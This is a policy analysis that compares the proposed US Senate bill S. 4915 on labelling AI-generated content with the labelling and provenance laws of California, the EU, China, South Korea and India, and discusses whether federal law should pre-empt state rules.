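Many AI companies must mark their output even if Congress never passes S. 4915. China began requiring labels in September 2025, and California and the European Union followed on 2 August 2026. These laws contain much of what the Senate bill proposes, although they differ on who must add a visible label and what platforms must do. The bill would leave California's law in place, so it wouldn't give companies the single national rule that many of them want.

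### California's AI Transparency Act

California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in 2025 and 2026. The version that took effect this August applied to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Their providers had to put hidden data in every image, video or recording the systems generated, let users add a visible label, and provide a free detection tool.

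On 30 September, less than two months after the visible option took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, whose text is in CalMatters' legislative database. The bill took effect immediately and removed both the visible option and the million-user threshold. The law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Even a student who makes a small image generator available there has to add hidden data to its images, as the federal bill would also require.

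The legislature may have dropped the visible option because, according to its findings, people lose trust when a visible label and the hidden data conflict. The idea seems to have met little resistance, since the state Senate had passed the bill by 33 votes to 1. *SB 1000* (2026), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports the vote.

The hidden data must identify the company, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also include a unique identifier for the file. The data must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The Senate bill does not directly require this.

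California's law applies whether or not a picture looks real and whether or not AI changed its meaning, so a cartoon dragon needs hidden data just as a fake explosion does. The main exception is for minor modifications such as cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to brightness. Using AI to erase a stranger from a holiday photograph isn't on that list, so the tool has to mark the result whoever the stranger was. Software can apply this rule far more easily than the federal bill's two tests. The rule can be this broad because hidden data doesn't change how a picture looks.

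A company that licenses its system to others must act within 72 hours of learning that a licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies. The company can end the licence, or notify the licensee and report any continued breach to the state attorney general. It does not have to monitor licensees. These rules are a milder form of the contract system that Schatz included in his 2023 bill and then abandoned.

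Large platforms have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which Newsom revised on 30 September by signing AB 2713. The text published by CalMatters requires platforms to detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies a file as AI-generated or as captured by a camera, and let them inspect the data. Platforms may ignore data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard, so if a company relies only on its own unusual watermark, platforms may not display it.

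These rules cover smaller platforms than the Senate bill would, because their threshold is 2 million monthly users rather than 10 million. Their definition of a platform also expressly includes messaging services that let someone send content to more than 100 people at once. The Senate bill is unclear on whether it covers private messaging.

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among the new protections. This probably refers to AB 2713, in which case the description is too broad. AB 2713 forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping such data, but it doesn't prohibit someone from removing it by taking a screenshot.

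California also regulates downloadable models, which the Senate bill handles badly. From January 2027, websites that host generative AI systems may not knowingly offer any that don't add the hidden data, according to Morgan Lewis. The state can act against the site that distributes a model, so it doesn't have to decide whether the developer is responsible for what users do with it. The rule won't remove copies that people already have, and some hosts abroad will ignore it.

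From 2028, manufacturers of cameras and recorders will have to let users include provenance data in what they capture. If many genuine photographs carry such data, viewers will be able to infer a little more from its absence than they can now. The Senate bill places no similar requirement on manufacturers, although it would require platforms to let photographers display provenance information.

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that left out the hidden data for 30 days would owe $150,000 if a court counted one violation a day, and much more if it counted each file separately. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county lawyers can all sue, while the Senate bill would rely on the FTC alone to enforce its labelling duties.

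### The European Union's Article 50

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the company that supplies an AI system must add a machine-readable mark to the system's output. If the output is a deepfake, the "deployer", meaning a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must add a visible label, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of official answers to common questions.

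This division has a practical advantage because the person who uses a picture knows where it will appear. The Senate bill leaves the decision to the AI company, which doesn't know where the picture will appear.

The disadvantage of the EU rule is that it excludes personal use. A private person who makes a fake picture of an explosion with AI and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, though the AI company must still add a hidden mark. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional and must label them.

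EU law is also more lenient toward satire than the Senate bill, which has no exemption for satire or film. If a deepfake is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, its maker can disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work. Ordinary film effects will often need no label because audiences don't expect them to be authentic. A similar provision would answer some of the free-speech objections to the Senate bill.

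The EU AI Act also requires AI companies to mark text. Professional users must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. The Authors Guild would get more of what it wants from the EU rule than from the bill it endorsed.

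All these duties now apply. Only the machine-readable marking duty was postponed, for systems already on the market before 2 August, and that postponement ended on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for breaking the marking rule as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

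The AI Act requires much less of platforms than the Senate bill. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that only passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer, and the guidelines only encourage it to preserve marks, as the law firm William Fry explains. This could undermine the marking duty, because the September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms removed most of the original marks. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists marking deepfakes among the ways the largest platforms can reduce risks to society, but this is less direct than an order to flag every marked file.

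### The European code of practice

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's marking and labelling duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, and it calls for using several kinds of mark together, including digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A company that doesn't sign the code has to prove to regulators that its own method is adequate.

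The code plays much the same role as the safe harbour in the Senate bill. The EU had the code ready less than eight weeks before the duties began, which left engineers little time. Under the Senate bill, the duties would begin before the safe harbour was ready.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's list of signatories to the section for AI companies doesn't include Luma or Kling AI, whose files did badly in the September audit. Their absence illustrates the limits of a voluntary code, although the law binds both companies in Europe whether or not they sign.

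### Early enforcement in Europe and California

As of early December, no fine under Article 50 or California's Act is publicly known. The laws are only four months old, and some regulators are still being set up. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December deadline, describes Poland's AI office as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. It opened on 28 October, almost three months after the duties began. The EU's common technical standards are also unfinished, so Europe has partly repeated the problem of duties starting before their standards exist.

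Early compliance was patchy. In August, Indicator and WITNESS found that more than half of the AI companies they checked had no dedicated public detector.

### China, South Korea and India

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, come closest to the Senate bill. AI companies must add hidden data to AI-generated files and, where the content could confuse the public, a label that people can see or hear. The measures cover text and virtual scenes as well as images, video and audio. They also ban maliciously removing or forging labels and supplying tools to do so.

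Chinese platforms must label a post as AI-generated if they find the hidden data, as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, and as suspected AI content if they find other traces of AI. The federal bill has nothing like the third category. Such a category would let a platform catch some fakes whose marks are gone, but detectors make mistakes, and a "suspected" label can discredit a genuine photograph.

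In China, a user can ask for a copy of AI-generated content without the visible label. The company may supply it after explaining the user's labelling responsibilities, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Congress could adopt a similar exception for film-makers and artists, but requiring companies to record who asked for unlabelled content would be hard to reconcile with the American protection of anonymous speech.

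South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that a service uses generative AI, to mark the output, and to make clear when a realistic picture or recording is artificial. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

India amended its internet rules in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic content must label it prominently and embed lasting provenance data where feasible. Large social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. An earlier draft would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that rule.

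### The duties compared

| Duty | S. 4915 | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, video and audio that pass two tests of meaning and belief | Images, video and audio, realistic or not | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video, audio, text and virtual scenes |
| Hidden data | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Visible label | AI company embeds it | Not required since 30 September 2026 | Professional users label deepfakes and some text | AI company adds it; users can ask for a copy without it |
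| Detection | Widely available tool; modest fee seems allowed | Free tool | Output must be detectable | No public tool required |
| Large platforms | Flag marked content and keep the marks | Similar, from January 2027 | Encouraged to keep marks | Check for marks and label suspected AI content too |
| Tampering by the public | Some acts and tools banned | No general ban in the Act | No general ban in the AI Act | Malicious removal and tools banned |
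| Cameras | No duty | Provenance option from 2028 | No duty | No duty |

Almost all existing labelling laws require hidden data in AI-generated content, so that part of the Senate bill would change little for a company that already sells its services in California or Europe. The requirement for an embedded visible label would change much more. It is also the part of the bill most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, and California has just decided not to require such a label.

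### Whether the United States has to catch up

Senator Mark Warner said in his office's announcement that it was time for the United States "to catch up and in fact lead the world". The federal government is behind, because no federal law imposes a general duty to label AI content, while China, South Korea, India and the EU all have one.

He is less right about the country, since California passed its law in 2024, before any of the Asian rules took effect, and its duties began on the same day as Europe's. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, quotes the academics who led work on the marking half of the European code as saying that California's law "played an instrumental role" in their negotiations. (The release gives the start date as 1 August, a day earlier than the statute.) One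 would expect generous remarks in such a release, but the timing supports them, because California had enacted its law about a year before the EU began work on the code.

A company in Texas that offers an image generator to Californians already has to follow California's rules, and it will probably use the same software for everyone. So Americans in other states may get much of the benefit of hidden marks without a federal law. That benefit isn't guaranteed, because a platform can choose to show provenance data only to users in California.

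Warner also wants the bill's approach to become the global standard. China already requires labels and bans removing them, including the malicious removal that the Senate bill seems not to cover. The bill could still put the United States ahead of Europe in regulating platforms and tampering.

### Chatbot notices and other federal bills

Several states already regulate chatbots that people might mistake for humans. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) describes California's SB 243, which has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. The operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human, and must remind users it knows are minors at least every three hours. New York requires similar reminders for users of any age. Maine requires businesses to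 tell consumers about a chatbot that might otherwise mislead them, while Utah's general rule mostly applies when a consumer asks. The EU requires a notice from the start of the first conversation unless it is obvious that the other party is AI. The Senate bill would require a notice in more situations than most of these laws do, because it applies even when nobody is likely to be misled, but it would not require reminders.

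In Congress, the CHATBOT Act and the GUARD Act also deal with notices on chatbots. Other bills target deception directly, including the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would prohibit certain digital impersonations of real or imaginary people (law firm Steptoe's August tracker of federal AI legislation, 2026). That bill fits FIRE's preference for punishing the fraud itself. If the police could find a scammer who cloned a grandson's voice, it would be a stronger deterrent than a label.

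### Following the bill and California's law together

Congress can override state laws by saying so in a statute, but S. 4915 has no such clause. Courts can still find that a federal law implicitly displaces a state one, chiefly when nobody could obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Neither seems likely here. The bill also preserves state officials' power to bring cases in state court under state law. That provision is confined to one subsection on enforcement, but it suggests that the drafters expected state laws to continue.

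A company would therefore have to satisfy both laws. For the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, the federal bill would require a visible notice in the picture, and both laws would require hidden data about the system, its version and the time. California would also require the company's name, a unique identifier and a statement of whether the system created or altered the picture. One hidden record could hold all of this data, so the extra work would be small.

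California's rules and the federal bill overlap less in other areas. California requires hidden data in an AI-generated cartoon dragon, but the federal bill would probably require nothing. A platform with 5 million monthly users will have duties in California from January, but would have none under the bill unless its revenue was high enough.

The federal safe harbour might also disappoint companies, because following an FTC-endorsed standard would protect them only from the FTC. California could still sue over a missing identifier. Similarly, if the FTC exempted film studios' tools, the makers of those tools would still have to add the hidden data California requires. They could argue that California was obstructing a decision Congress had left to the FTC, but a court could easily answer that the FTC had exempted them only from the federal rule.

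The bill would set a national minimum and let states add to it. That would not resolve President Trump's complaint about inconsistent state labelling rules, and it could initially give companies another set of rules to follow.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a single standard point out that a company that generates a picture in Nevada can't know whether somebody will view it in California or New York. If each state required its own hidden data, the company would have to include all of it in every picture. Visible labels could be worse, because a picture carrying several states' wording would be ugly and confusing.

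Software companies make this argument about AI regulation generally. When California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Meta also warned, when it signed the European code, that a growing collection of labels could end up "overwhelming people" and add complexity for companies, the marketing news site PPC Land reported.

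The argument for a single federal rule is stronger since California removed its user threshold. The state's law now applies even to a two-person start-up, which, unlike a large company, can't pay lawyers to follow fifty legislatures.

The predicted patchwork of rules hasn't caused much trouble for labelling yet, though. California's hidden data must work with widely recognised industry standards, and the people who led the European marking work say their rules are aligned with California's. Companies are also converging on their own. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on its SynthID watermark. The argument for a single standard is stronger for visible labels, because states could easily choose incompatible wording. But California no longer requires a visible option, so for now the argument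 is mostly about laws that states might pass later.

### The case for leaving states free

Becker responds that California acted "in the absence of federal leadership". A labelling bill has been pending in Congress for most of the time since July 2023, but neither version is known to have received even a committee vote. In that time, California passed a labelling law, delayed it, extended it to platforms and cameras, put it into force and amended it again.

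States can also test ideas on a smaller scale. California tried an optional visible label and removed it within two months. If Congress had put the same requirement in a federal statute, companies might have had to follow it for years. But California's label didn't last long enough to show whether people used the option, so other states can learn more from the legislature's reasons than from any results.

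A weak federal rule that overrode state laws could leave the public with less protection than it has now. If Congress passed S. 4915 with only one change, a clause overriding every state labelling law, Californians would gain a visible label and a ban on some kinds of tampering. They would lose the rules for cameras and for websites that host downloadable models, a guaranteed free detection tool, the direct requirement to make hidden data durable, and coverage of platforms with 2 million to 10 million users.

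The usual objection, and a fair one, is that California in effect makes rules for people who can't vote there. But companies choose whether to apply California's rules nationally, and hidden data does little harm to a viewer in Ohio who never looks at it. A visible label required by one state would be harder to defend this way, because viewers in other states could see it.

Some supporters of state AI laws also want federal regulation. Newsom's office called for robust national AI regulation on the day he signed the auditing laws. OpenAI supported those laws while asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Much of the disagreement is about whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules than a federal law does.

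### Attempts to override state AI laws

The best-known attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI systems, with exceptions for laws that treat AI like other technology. California's labelling law applies specifically to AI, so the moratorium would almost certainly have blocked it.

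Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That could include labelling laws. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and California's Act is now harder to challenge because it doesn't require AI companies to put any visible statement on a customer's work.

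The order also called for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exemptions for certain subjects such as child safety and states' own use of AI. Labelling was not one of the exempted subjects. A law on that model might leave state rules on children's companion chatbots in place but override those on AI images.

More pre-emption proposals followed in 2026, but none is known to have become law by early December. The effect of any future proposal on state labelling laws would depend largely on how it describes the laws it overrides. A clause limited to the safety of the most advanced models would not affect California's Act, but one that covered any state rule on AI "systems" or "outputs" would probably override it, unless Congress made an exception for consumer protection.

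A narrower clause could deal with the main practical problem by setting one national format for hidden data and one wording for visible labels, and barring states from requiring different ones. States could still decide which smaller platforms, cameras and model-hosting sites to cover, and could keep their own rules on chatbots, elections and fraud. Companies would then need only one technical system, and states could close gaps Congress missed. But a bad national format would bind everyone, so Congress should not enact the clause until the bill's working group has published its standards and somebody has tested them.
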